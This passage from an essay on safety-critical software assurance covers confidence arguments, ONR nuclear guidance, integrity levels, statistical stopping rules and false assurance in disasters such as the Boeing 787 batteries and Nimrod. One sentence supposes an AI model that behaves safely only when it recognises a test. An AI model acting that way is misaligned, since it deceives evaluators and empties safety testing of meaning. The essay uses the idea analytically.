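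At the lowest of the framework's four levels, enough doubt may remain that the software could violate a safety requirement in abnormal conditions. At the second-highest level, the supplier must have taken "all reasonably practicable steps" to demonstrate that the software will always meet the requirement, which is close to ACARP. But for the most critical software, the framework requires "absolute assurance", with no uncertainty.

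No supplier could literally provide that. Hawkins and Kelly themselves list the weaknesses of each kind of evidence: tests may not trigger every possible output, reviews are subjective, and formal analysis depends on the accuracy of the model. A year earlier, they and their colleagues had written that only a few assertions in a safety argument can be certain. The top level also removes cost from the decision for the systems on which operators spend the most. A purchaser who applies it will still have to decide how much doubt is small enough to disregard, which ACARP was supposed to settle.

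The University of York's *Software Safety Evidence Selection and Assurance* (2011) gives more general advice on choosing evidence and justifying that it is sufficient. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from a British network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club, covers a later version of the idea of separate arguments, which treats risk, confidence and conformance with standards separately.

### Objections to separating the arguments

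Deciding whether something belongs in the safety argument or the confidence argument can be hard. In the insulin pump example, the pump's internal checks appear in the confidence argument as a reason not to worry about tampering. But a check that detects a dangerous alteration and raises an alarm also protects the patient. Hawkins and colleagues want everything with a direct role in controlling a hazard to go in the safety argument, so by their rule the check belongs there. Engineers can describe the check in the safety argument, with evidence that it works, and refer to it from the confidence argument. If they mention it only as a reason for confidence, reviewers may not ask whether it works.

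Size is another difficulty. A safety argument with 200 assertions would need 200 pieces of confidence argument, each with its own evidence and gaps. Hawkins and colleagues concede that this may be impractical for a large system, and suggest concentrating on the assertions behind the most important reductions in risk. They report from early experience that separating the confidence argument from the safety argument made arguments clearer and the core safety argument shorter. But moving material out of the core argument would shorten it anyway, so its length is weak evidence that engineers would write less or reviewers read less overall.

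A reviewer who considers each gap separately may also miss how doubts accumulate. Suppose a safety case needs 50 assertions to be true, and the engineers are 99% confident in each. Each gap may look acceptable, but if the doubts are independent, the chance that all 50 assertions are true is only about 60%. If no two assertions can be false together, the chance is 50%.

Hawkins and colleagues recommend examining connections across the whole confidence argument, because overall confidence depends on more than the individual judgements. Strong evidence in one part of a safety case can compensate for a gap elsewhere, so one false assertion need not make the system dangerous. But two lines of argument that look independent may share a gap, for example if both rely on the same incomplete list of hazards.

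Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) take a different approach, Assurance 2.0, in which they ask whether the logic of an assurance case is sound, how probable its claims are, whether the case survives deliberate attempts to refute it, and what risks remain. Assigning probabilities would immediately expose the problem with the 50 assertions. But the probabilities are only as good as the judgements behind them, and an assessor who writes 99% next to every assertion may not have good reasons for any of the figures.

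### Independent confidence building in British nuclear regulation

British nuclear inspectors look for reliability and confidence separately, though they divide the work differently. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), an operator must show "production excellence", meaning that the developers did high-quality work at every stage from the specification to the installed system. It must also provide "independent confidence building", in which people independent of the supplier examine the finished system, its production process and the supplier's tests.

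Software needs both careful development and checks of the finished code, because good developers still make mistakes and even a thorough check covers only a small part of what the code could do. ONR and other nuclear regulators agree that a software assessment cannot be limited to checking and testing the end product.

*Production excellence* and *confidence building* were already keywords of *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), an earlier edition of the guide. The March 2011 revision of the safety report for the UK EPR, the reactor design chosen for Hinkley Point C, added a section on both, including statistical testing (EDF Energy, 2012). The current guide dates from December 2023, contains no technical changes from the previous issue, and is due for a major review in December 2026.

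The procedure applies to a wide range of equipment. An operator normally needs it to claim any probability of failure on demand (pfd) below about 3 in 10 for a computer-based safety system. Even with it, ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest pfd that anyone can currently justify for a single system. The amount of work depends on how important the system is to safety. Stronger evidence on one side may reduce what ONR expects on the other, but neither side is allowed to be weak.

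If independent checks reveal a significant number of faults, ONR requires the operator to do more than correct them, because the faults are also evidence that the production process was worse than it seemed. The operator has to re-examine that process for similar errors elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected system. The corrections may have lowered the pfd, but the operator still has to rebuild the confidence lost when the faults were found.

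ONR also wants operators to keep independent confidence building separate from work that compensates for poor production. Suppose the supplier never analysed its code, and the operator fills the gap by running an analysis tool. If the independent team then runs the same tool on the same code, it will get the same results and miss the same faults. The team can still analyse the code, but should do so differently, perhaps with another tool. For a similar reason, ONR prefers the team to use different methods from the supplier's wherever reasonably practicable.

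The critics at Sizewell B would have had a stronger position under this guidance. ONR highly recommends statistical testing to demonstrate a numerical reliability. It also expects operators to justify their confidence in a system and explain why further measures are not reasonably practicable, which is very close to ACARP. An operator who wanted to omit the tests would have to give a reason. Since the 4,600 tests would take only 16 days, the reason would probably be the cost of building a realistic simulator and a dependable checker, or the difficulty of finding out how often each kind of emergency occurs.

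Statistical tests are still not compulsory. ONR wants the safety case for software to rest mainly on deterministic methods, such as analysis of the code, supported by statistical methods where appropriate. An operator with unusually thorough analysis might persuade an inspector that the tests would add too little to justify their cost.

Confidence building can also affect the calculated risk of a whole plant. ONR generally treats a claimed pfd as a cautious limit that the operator is 95 to 99% sure the system meets, but analysts who model a whole power station typically use best estimates. With a uniform prior, 46,000 passed tests justify 99% confidence in a pfd below 1 in 10,000, while the average pfd is about 1 in 46,000. An analyst who used the average as a best estimate would therefore calculate a lower risk for the same plant than one who used the limit. A research report for ONR recommended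 adding guidance on how independent confidence-building measures could support best estimates for software.

ONR relies on people with different responsibilities to judge when another measure would stop being reasonably practicable, and to check each other's work. It gives no formula for that judgement. The independent team chooses its own methods and has to justify them. For the most important systems, qualified people outside that team should then justify the whole combination of measures, and the inspector decides whether to accept their reasons.

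## Rules for deciding when to stop testing

Inspectors may disagree about how much evidence is enough, and an operator can't easily predict what each will accept. A fixed rule would settle this in advance. It could depend on how much harm the system might do, how confident people have become in it, or whether another test is worth its price.

### Levels set by the stakes

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs). ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has four similar levels, and DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, has five, from A for the most critical software to E. An engineer works out the level from what a failure could do, and the standard prescribes the evidence for that level. According to *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software. The developer can stop after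 meeting all of them.

This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate a probability, and a supplier can roughly predict the work before signing a contract. The extra work may also help, because at levels A to C, DO-178C puts a more detailed set of requirements between the high-level requirements and the code, so engineers check two small steps instead of one large one.

People also read the levels as failure rates. In IEC 61508, SIL 4 for continuously operating equipment means between one dangerous failure per 100 million hours and one per billion hours. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) reports that DO-178C and the aviation regulations treat level A as suitable for a failure probability of 1 in a billion and level D for 1 in 1,000. Yet the previous edition, DO-178B, warned that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment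 of a failure rate".

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a large gap between the rigour of a development process and the failure rate that rigour is supposed to demonstrate. Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate of between one per 1,000 hours and one per 10,000. Level A software is supposed to fail at least 100,000 times less often than that, and this claim rests on the belief that careful work produces software that reliable. They cite two safety researchers who doubted this. Redmill regarded the methods listed for each safety integrity level as value judgements. McDermid thought the evidence did not show that the processes for higher levels produced lower failure rates, though he did not consider his assessment conclusive.

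A developer can also complete a standard's list of required evidence with items that support very little. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, criticize guidance such as IEC 61508 for not explaining why the listed items are enough. For each item, they would ask whether that type of evidence can support the claim, whether this particular item does, and whether it was produced in a trustworthy way. A code review can find mistakes but can't directly demonstrate that the software does what it should. If a test's expected outputs are wrong, the software can pass while doing the wrong thing.

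Rigour may be better evidence for a different claim, that the software has no dangerous faults at all. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the figure of one in a billion is officially only an aid to judgement. The underlying requirement is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. If an assessor has confidence c that there is no dangerous fault, and a faulty system would fail on a fraction q of flights, the chance of n flights without a failure is

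c + (1 − c)(1 − q)ⁿ

If a regulator is 90% confident that a type of aircraft has no dangerous fault, the probability that it will fly without a dangerous failure is at least 90% for any number of flights, and nobody has to measure a tiny failure rate. But a regulator that accepted ten types of aircraft on this basis should expect one of them to have a dangerous fault, so it also needs some evidence from flying.

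An aircraft that has made a tenth of the n flights without a failure has at least a 93% chance of completing the rest, even under the worst assumption about q. The Airbus A320 family had made more than 150 million flights by 2019, while test flights before certification might number only 1,000. That is far too few to provide evidence for the whole life of the type, but enough for the first few months of a small fleet, whose record would then support the next few months of a larger one. Testers can therefore stop when they have enough evidence for the next stage of use. Somebody still has to judge the development work to justify the 90%, because DO-178C does not supply that figure.

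### A confidence target, and what to do after a failure

Under a confidence target, testing stops once the results support a required level of confidence that the failure rate is below a set limit. With a uniform prior, 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000 requires 4,602 tests without a failure. The target doesn't specify what to do if the system fails before then.

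Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, took up this problem after discussions about a reactor's protection system. The operator had agreed to run about 5,000 simulated demands, and everyone accepted that it would have to repair any fault found. One proposal was to restart the count after a repair, which is the usual precaution.

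An operator who restarts the test run after a repair disregards the earlier failure, which is evidence that the developers did poor work or that the system is too complex. Anyone who kept restarting would eventually get a clean run, even if the repairs improved nothing. A system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete about one run in a hundred without failing.

Littlewood and Wright instead keep the whole record and assume that repairs don't change the pfd. After j failures in N demands, a uniform prior gives a beta(j + 1, N − j + 1) posterior. They use it to calculate how large N must be for each of two targets: 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000, and a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46 demands without a failure. They chose the second target because it also takes 4,602 passes at the start. The last column gives a more cautious version of that target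 by Salako and Muhammad.

| Failures so far | Total demands, pfd below 1 in 1,000 | Total demands, no failure in the next 46 | The same, with a worst-case prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

If the system fails on its 1,000th demand, it then needs 5,635 passes in a row to meet the pfd target, more than the original test required. But if it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033, which is an easier test than the one it just failed. Littlewood and Wright thought this was not cautious enough for a safety-critical system.

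The target for future demands avoids this. After j failures in N demands, the chance of no failure in the next m is approximately

(N / (N + m))ʲ⁺¹

Each failure therefore adds about 4,627 demands to the total, and even a failure on the last demand leads to a slightly longer second test. The target also measures how likely the system is to work for some period, which is what an operator wants to know.

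Assuming that a repair changes nothing is pessimistic if the repair is good, but it is optimistic if the repair is bad, since a bad repair could raise the probability of failure on demand by any amount. Littlewood and Wright acknowledged this but did not try to model it.

The uniform prior also matters a great deal. Salako and Muhammad keep only what it implies about three ranges: pfds below 1 in a million, pfds between that and 1 in 10,000, and higher ones. They assume the worst within each range, which raises the original requirement tenfold. If the assessor sets the second boundary at 1 in 1,000 instead, a single failure makes the target impossible to reach, however many tests the system then passes. The failure rules out a perfect program, and in the worst case all the remaining belief is in a pfd of 1 in 1,000. A system with that pfd has only a 95.5% chance of handling 46 demands.

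All these figures assume independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably high pfd can still be very likely to get through a long test without failing. The paper instead builds the assessor's doubt about independence into the calculation.

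### Confidence in a whole argument

A test record supports one claim, but a safety case may contain hundreds. If an assessor could calculate confidence in the main claim from confidence in the others, the developer could stop gathering evidence once the calculated confidence reached a target.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another. Six used theories that represent belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately, and one used weighted averages. For most of the techniques, the only evidence was an example that gave a plausible answer. The best evidence came from an experiment and a survey. In the experiment, researchers used the answers of 31 master's students both to calibrate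 their technique and to assess it. In the survey, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that another technique would make assessments more accurate.

The NASA researchers then altered the published examples to see whether the answers stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques, and two of the others had no worked example they could reproduce.

One technique scores how sufficient the evidence is for each claim. For a system with 21 hazards and good evidence about all of them, the main safety claim scored 0.80. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence about one hazard nearly worthless, and the score dropped only to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the technique. Next they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.08.

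Another technique gave 90.0% confidence that a system was safe when the assessor was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and 86.4% when the assessor was only 0.1% sure.

Few of the proposals explained how to use the result. If a technique gives 80% confidence, an assessor still doesn't know whether to accept the system or ask for more evidence. Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy, nobody could justify relying on these techniques to decide whether to deploy a critical system.

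Bloomfield and Rushby previously suggested either multiplying the confidence in every claim or adding up the doubts. Both methods produce low confidence for long arguments, such as the earlier one with 50 assertions. Bloomfield and Rushby now recommend them only in special cases. The first step in their 2025 method is to determine how the smaller claims relate to the larger one. The table applies some of the possible relationships to three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

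| Relation between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and they may be related in any way | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Take the average | 85% |
| Each is an independent reason to believe the larger claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

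The range from 55% to 99.7% comes entirely from the relation that the assessor chooses. As a safeguard, the method multiplies the result by confidence in a side claim that the chosen relation is right. In one example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an independent analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but the assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent enough, so the final figure is just under 90%, which is lower than for testing alone. The calculation gives no credit if the side claim is false, although the test results would still count for something.

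Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the counterexamples don't apply to their method. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged every claim true and the logic sound, so they would never calculate it for an argument with nearly worthless evidence about one hazard. The side claim that the hazard list is complete also affects the result. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument and 0.1% confidence in that claim, overall confidence would be 0.09%.

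This answers the extreme cases, but mostly by relying on the reviewers to catch them. Suppose reviewers accept twenty claims, each about a different hazard, with 99% confidence in nineteen and 60% in the other. The average is 97%, which is the chance that the system will handle the next hazard if all twenty are equally likely to arise. But a safety case often has to show that the system can handle all twenty, and the chance of that is at most 60%. An assessor who uses the average instead will hide the weak claim, much as the older techniques did.

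The method has no track record of predicting which systems fail, so direct evidence is still needed. Its inventors treat it as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments and for deciding where less evidence is enough for less critical systems.

Sometimes another change is more useful than more testing. Using a Bayesian network with invented probabilities, Bloomfield and Rushby calculated that an incorrect program would pass its tests 33% of the time, partly because the checker was unreliable. Requiring a specification that was easy to test against reduced this to 13%.

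For critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby say developers can stop when "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision", rather than when they reach a particular number. Value-of-information analysis applies the same idea to doubts when people can estimate how much resolving them is worth.

### When another test costs more than it gains

The good-or-bad system has a 90% chance of a pfd of 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of a pfd of 1 in 100. With the stakes used earlier, deploying it gains £11 million on average if it is good and loses £88 million if it is bad. If the assessor learns only whether the system passed all n test demands, and refuses it otherwise, the decision is worth, in millions of pounds,

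9.9 × 0.9999ⁿ − 8.8 × 0.99ⁿ

The last column of the table subtracts £2,000 for each demand.

| Test demands | Chance that a good system is refused | Chance that a bad system passes | Worth before test costs (£ million) | Worth after test costs (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 36.6% | 6.58 | 6.38 |
| 300 | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.18 | 8.58 |
| 340 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.28 | 8.60 |
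| 450 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 9.37 | 8.47 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Less than 0.01% | 8.96 | 6.96 |
| 4,600 | 36.9% | Practically 0% | 6.25 | −2.95 |

Even if demands were free, the assessor should stop after about 450. By then a bad system has almost no chance of passing, and further demands mainly give a good system more chances to fail. If each demand costs £2,000, the best number is about 340. The exact number hardly matters, since stopping at 300 instead loses only about £20,000.

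A good system would fail a requirement of 4,600 passes 37% of the time. The tests would add £5.1 million to the value of the decision but cost £9.2 million. Stopping at the first failure would cut the average cost to about £6.7 million, which is still more than the benefit.

Counting the failures helps more in a long test than it did with 500 demands. With 1,000 demands, accepting up to two failures would raise the worth before costs from £8.96 million to £9.87 million. But that could mean deploying a system with a known fault, which the regulator in Littlewood and Wright's case would not allow. A test of 4,600 demands would still cost too much, since even perfect knowledge of which kind of system it was would add only £8.8 million.

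These results depend on the prior and the stakes. The next table again assumes £2,000 a demand and a simple pass or fail.

| Chance that the system is good | Harm per failure | Best decision without tests | Best number of demands | Gain from testing, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £10 million | Refuse | 510 | £3.9 million |
| 90% | £10 million | Deploy | 340 | £7.5 million |
| 99% | £10 million | Deploy | 105 | £250,000 |
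| 99.9% | £10 million | Deploy | 0 | None |
| 90% | £100 million | Refuse | 610 | £260,000 |
| 90% | More than £120 million | Refuse | 0 | None |

The 500 tests were worth nothing to the assessor who was 99.9% sure the system was good, and a pass-or-fail test of any other length would also be worth nothing. A failure would raise the chance that the system is bad to 9% at most, and deployment is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 11%.

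Greater potential harm justifies more testing only up to a point. If a failure would cost more than £120 million, even a good system's expected harm would exceed its £12 million benefit, so the operator should refuse it without testing. Standards with fixed levels always require more evidence as the stakes rise, so they would make the operator pay to test a system it should not use.

The prior also has to be right about how bad the system might be. Suppose the 10% chance is of a pfd of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 100. Such a system passes 340 demands about half the time, and deploying it by mistake loses £8 million instead of £88 million. The 340 tests would then add only about £60,000 to the expected value of the decision, and they would cost £680,000.

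The rule can't stop an operator from overstating its confidence to avoid testing, but it can show which mistake would be worse. Suppose a supplier puts the chance that the system is good at 99%, and the regulator puts it at 50%. If the supplier is right, running the regulator's 510 demands instead of the supplier's 105 wastes about £0.9 million on average. If the regulator is right, deploying the system after only 105 passes leaves everyone about £14 million worse off than the longer test would.

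## How added evidence can produce false confidence

The calculations behind these stopping rules assume that a bad system is much less likely to pass than a good one. If that assumption is wrong, an operator can follow a rule exactly, become very confident, and deploy a system that is no safer than it was before the tests.

### Tests that a bad system would pass

In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787 airliners nine days apart. One caught fire in a parked aircraft, and the other forced an emergency landing. In both batteries, a short circuit in one cell had overheated its neighbours. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had CT-scanned every battery for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and its inspections had rejected fewer than 1 in 100. Investigators later found that neither defect was visible at the scanners' resolution settings. When they took apart batteries that had been in service,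 they found many defects.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use this as an example of "probative blindness", in which a safety activity makes people more confident than its ability to reveal real problems justifies. The term applies to a particular use of a technique, since a CT scan at a finer resolution might have shown the defects. To find examples, they looked for activities that people expected to be informative but left everyone's beliefs unchanged. However, a good test of a good system may also leave a confident engineer's beliefs unchanged, so unchanged beliefs alone are not enough to identify probative blindness.

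A simple check is to ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false. Bayes' theorem can be written in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the result is not evidence. Philosophers discuss a similar condition on beliefs, called sensitivity. *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) defines a sensitive belief as one the person would not hold if it were false.

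Suppose 90% of a factory's batteries are sound, so the odds that a battery is sound are 9 to 1. A scanner passes 99% of sound batteries and 10% of defective ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 9.9, which raises the chance that the battery is sound to 98.9%. If the scanner's resolution is too coarse to detect the defects, it passes 99% of both kinds, and a pass leaves the chance at 90%. The coarse scanner rejects 1% of batteries, but so would a good scanner in a factory that made almost no defective ones. The factory could tell which situation it was in by scanning some batteries with known defects.

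For the good-or-bad system, a good system passes all 500 tests 95.1% of the time and a bad one 0.66% of the time, so 500 passes have a likelihood ratio of about 145. If the simulator never produces the emergencies that the bad system mishandles, the ratio is about 1 for any number of tests. The ratio is also about 1 when the bad system is an AI model that behaves safely only when it recognises a test.

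People can also weaken a good test by repeating it until it passes. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010, the crew lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to check whether the cement in the well was holding back oil and gas. The pressure rose after each of three attempts, which should have counted as a failure. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" in the surrounding pipe and ran a different test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low, so they accepted the result, although the pressure in the drill pipe was still high. The well blew out the same day, and 11 people died.

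Suppose a leaking well has a 10% chance of passing a leak test and a sound one has a 99% chance. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of about 10 in favor of the well being sound. If the crew can make up to four independent attempts and report only that the well passed, a leaking well will be reported as passing 34% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 3. If the well passed only on the fourth attempt, the full record, including the three failures, would be overwhelming evidence of a leak.

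Rae and Alexander chose four well-documented disasters, so their cases can show how probative blindness happens but not how common it is.

### Evidence with a shared flaw

GS Yuasa also drove a nail through a battery cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this one documented test that a short circuit in a single cell would not spread. Thales, which designed the system containing the batteries, relied on this conclusion in its risk analysis. Boeing then relied on Thales's analysis, and the American aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The apparent agreement of four organisations depended on the same nail test, which GS Yuasa had run on a development battery that was below its maximum operating temperature.

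*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models this kind of dependence. Its imaginary safety case gives two reasons to believe that a program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 1 in 1,000: the program has passed a long series of tests, and engineers have proved that it meets its specification. The first reason depends on the checker that judges the test results, and the second depends on the specification. If somebody built the checker from the specification, a mistake in one is likely to be in the other too.

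In one example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, the program passes 4,602 tests, and the proof succeeds. If the checker is sure to be right whenever the specification is wrong, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.02%. With the same evidence, the doubt is 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the checker is instead sure to be wrong in that case.

Two reasons are still often better than one. In another example, each reason alone leaves 12% doubt, and together they leave 4.5%. But an assessor who treated the reasons as independent would multiply the doubts and get 1.4%.

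Favourable evidence can even lower confidence. In the most extreme example, an expert starts 99.6% sure that a program's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. The program then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence drops to 66.8%.

This happens because the result is much better than the expert expected. The expert had expected a pfd of about 1 in 2,500, which satisfies the claim but should cause about seven failures in that many tests. A clean record had less than a 1% chance if the checker worked, but it was certain if the checker was faulty, because in the model a faulty checker misses every failure. The expert's probability that the checker is faulty therefore rises from 0.6% to 47%. If the checker is faulty, the specification is probably wrong too, and the expert believes that a program written to a wrong specification would fail on about a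 third of demands. An assessor who had assumed that the checker worked would have ended up more than 99.99% sure of the claim.

A successful proof can also lower confidence. In another example, 10,006 passed tests raise confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but adding the proof lowers it to 96.7%. The expert expected fewer than 1 in 100 programs to pass a proof against a correct specification, while the model assumes that every program passes against a wrong one. The successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.03% to about 4%.

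Littlewood and Wright found these examples by a numerical search and thought some of the beliefs in them were probably unrealistic. They took no position on whether real experts' beliefs would lead to the same results. If the claim is that the program is perfect, passing more tests can never lower confidence in it in their model, because a perfect program passes whether or not the checker works. For other claims, an engineer who sees a surprisingly clean record should test the checker, perhaps by giving it a program with a known fault.

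### Doubt about the argument itself

The whole argument may also contain a mistake that nobody has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the calculation is sound. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety case calculates a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is 1 in 100. The estimated risk is then

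0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possible flaw. More tests of the same kind rely on the same assumptions, so they can reduce only the other one. Even if they reduced it to zero, the estimate would still be 10 in a million. The actual risk could be much lower or much higher than that.

The same formula gives the earlier worst-case bound, x + y − xy, if we assume that the risk is 1 when the claim is false.

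According to the Boeing 787's safety assessment, a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in 10 billion flight hours. Two batteries failed within the first 52,000 hours. If the calculation had been right, the chance of even one failure in that time would have been at most about 1 in 190,000, so a flaw in the analysis was a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never get retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis that put the risk of disaster from a particle collider in New York State below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance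 of at least one error was about 0.3%. Two researchers found a flaw in the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, but until then the operators had been relying on an unsound argument.

The smaller the calculated probability of a disaster, the less it affects the overall risk estimate. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With a figure that small, practically all of the estimated risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong.

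The weak point of the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that it is the hardest number to estimate. If it were 1 in 10,000 in the first example instead of 1 in 100, the total would be only 1.1 in a million, and the possible flaw would hardly matter. But a developer who claims a risk of 1 in a billion, and admits a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, needs a reason to believe that the risk would be below 1 in a million even if the calculation were wrong.

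A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower. But as with the lopsided beliefs about the pfd, the true risk can be much further above an estimate of 1 in a million than below it.

A second argument can lower the estimated risk if it rests on different assumptions. Suppose it also shows that the risk is no more than 1 in a million, has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, and shares no assumptions with the first. The chance that both are flawed is 1 in 100,000. If the risk in that case is still 1 in 100, the total falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. An argument that repeats the first one's assumptions would leave the total at 11 in a million.

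### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the official inquiry, said in a speech that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was finished in March 2005, eighteen months before the fire. The report called the safety case "riddled with errors" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

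According to the report, the people who wrote the safety case began by believing that the Nimrod was safe. Rae and Alexander add that others saw the work as a chance to document the organisation's existing confidence. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. If a team would call an aircraft safe whether or not it was, the team's conclusion has a likelihood ratio of 1, and another year of the same work would not change that.

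In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. Haddon-Cave also recommended calling safety cases "risk cases". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, however, says that the use of safety cases contributed to the accident by creating a culture of "paper safety". Both may be right, since a careful analysis might have found the leak hazard, and the careless one reassured people who would otherwise have kept looking.

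Paperwork can even make people forget a danger. In 2009, the Australian government started a programme to insulate homes, and its staff held workshops to identify the risks. Early discussions included the installers' training and safety, but the final risk register left these out. The minister was still told that the assessment had been comprehensive. Four installers died within a year of the programme's announcement.

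### Past success and wider use

A long record of success can also seem like stronger evidence of safety than it is. Before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, space shuttles had flown 24 missions and returned every time. With a uniform prior, 24 successes justify 95% confidence only that the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight is below about 1 in 9.

Some of those missions had also produced warnings. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the seals had held, so the flights counted as successes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the resulting attitude the "normalisation of deviance". As Rae and Alexander explain it, once a warning sign becomes routine, people stop treating it as a sign of danger.

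Engineers at the company that made the boosters warned against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that they had no large statistical trials to support their warning. NASA had none showing that the launch was safe either. Rae and Alexander describe a pattern, in this accident and others, of people judging unfavourable risk assessments more strictly than favourable ones. If managers question every bad result and accept every good one, an unsafe system is more likely to end up with a clean record.

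The same thing happened with the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank. The original design was not supposed to shed any debris, but large amounts came off on the first flight. Before a mission in 2002, a NASA report put the chance of losing foam from one particular area at 1%. The report left out several known losses and counted flights with no record as flights with no loss. A later review put the chance at about 10%. On the next mission, in 2003, foam from that area damaged *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth.

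Confidence can also raise the actual risk by encouraging people to use a system more. Rae and Alexander call safety activities "risk enablers" as well as risk controls. Suppose the operator of the good-or-bad system initially plans to use it for 1,000 demands, with 1.09 expected failures. After 500 passed tests reduce the average pfd to 0.000108, the operator decides to use it for 10,000 demands instead. The expected number of failures is now 1.08, almost the same as before.

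The actual risk is ten times higher, though. A good system will cause an average of 1 failure instead of 0.1, and a bad one will cause 100 instead of 10. The wider use may still be worthwhile, because the benefits also grow. But if the tests could not have revealed the bad system's faults, the average pfd is still 0.00109, and the operator should expect 10.9 failures, ten times as many as it thinks.

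### Leveson's criticism and Hawkins's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins summarises three of her objections. Safety cases encourage confirmation bias because their writers set out to show that a system is safe. Developers often write them after finishing the design, when it is too late for the analysis to change much. Developers can also end up writing them only because a regulator requires them.

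Hobbs (2015) reports in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. But the problem may not be specific to safety cases. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer from it badly too. The Boeing 787 battery assessment suggests that they sometimes do, because Boeing's authorised representatives and the regulator's engineers reviewed it several times without noticing that its main assumptions lacked support.

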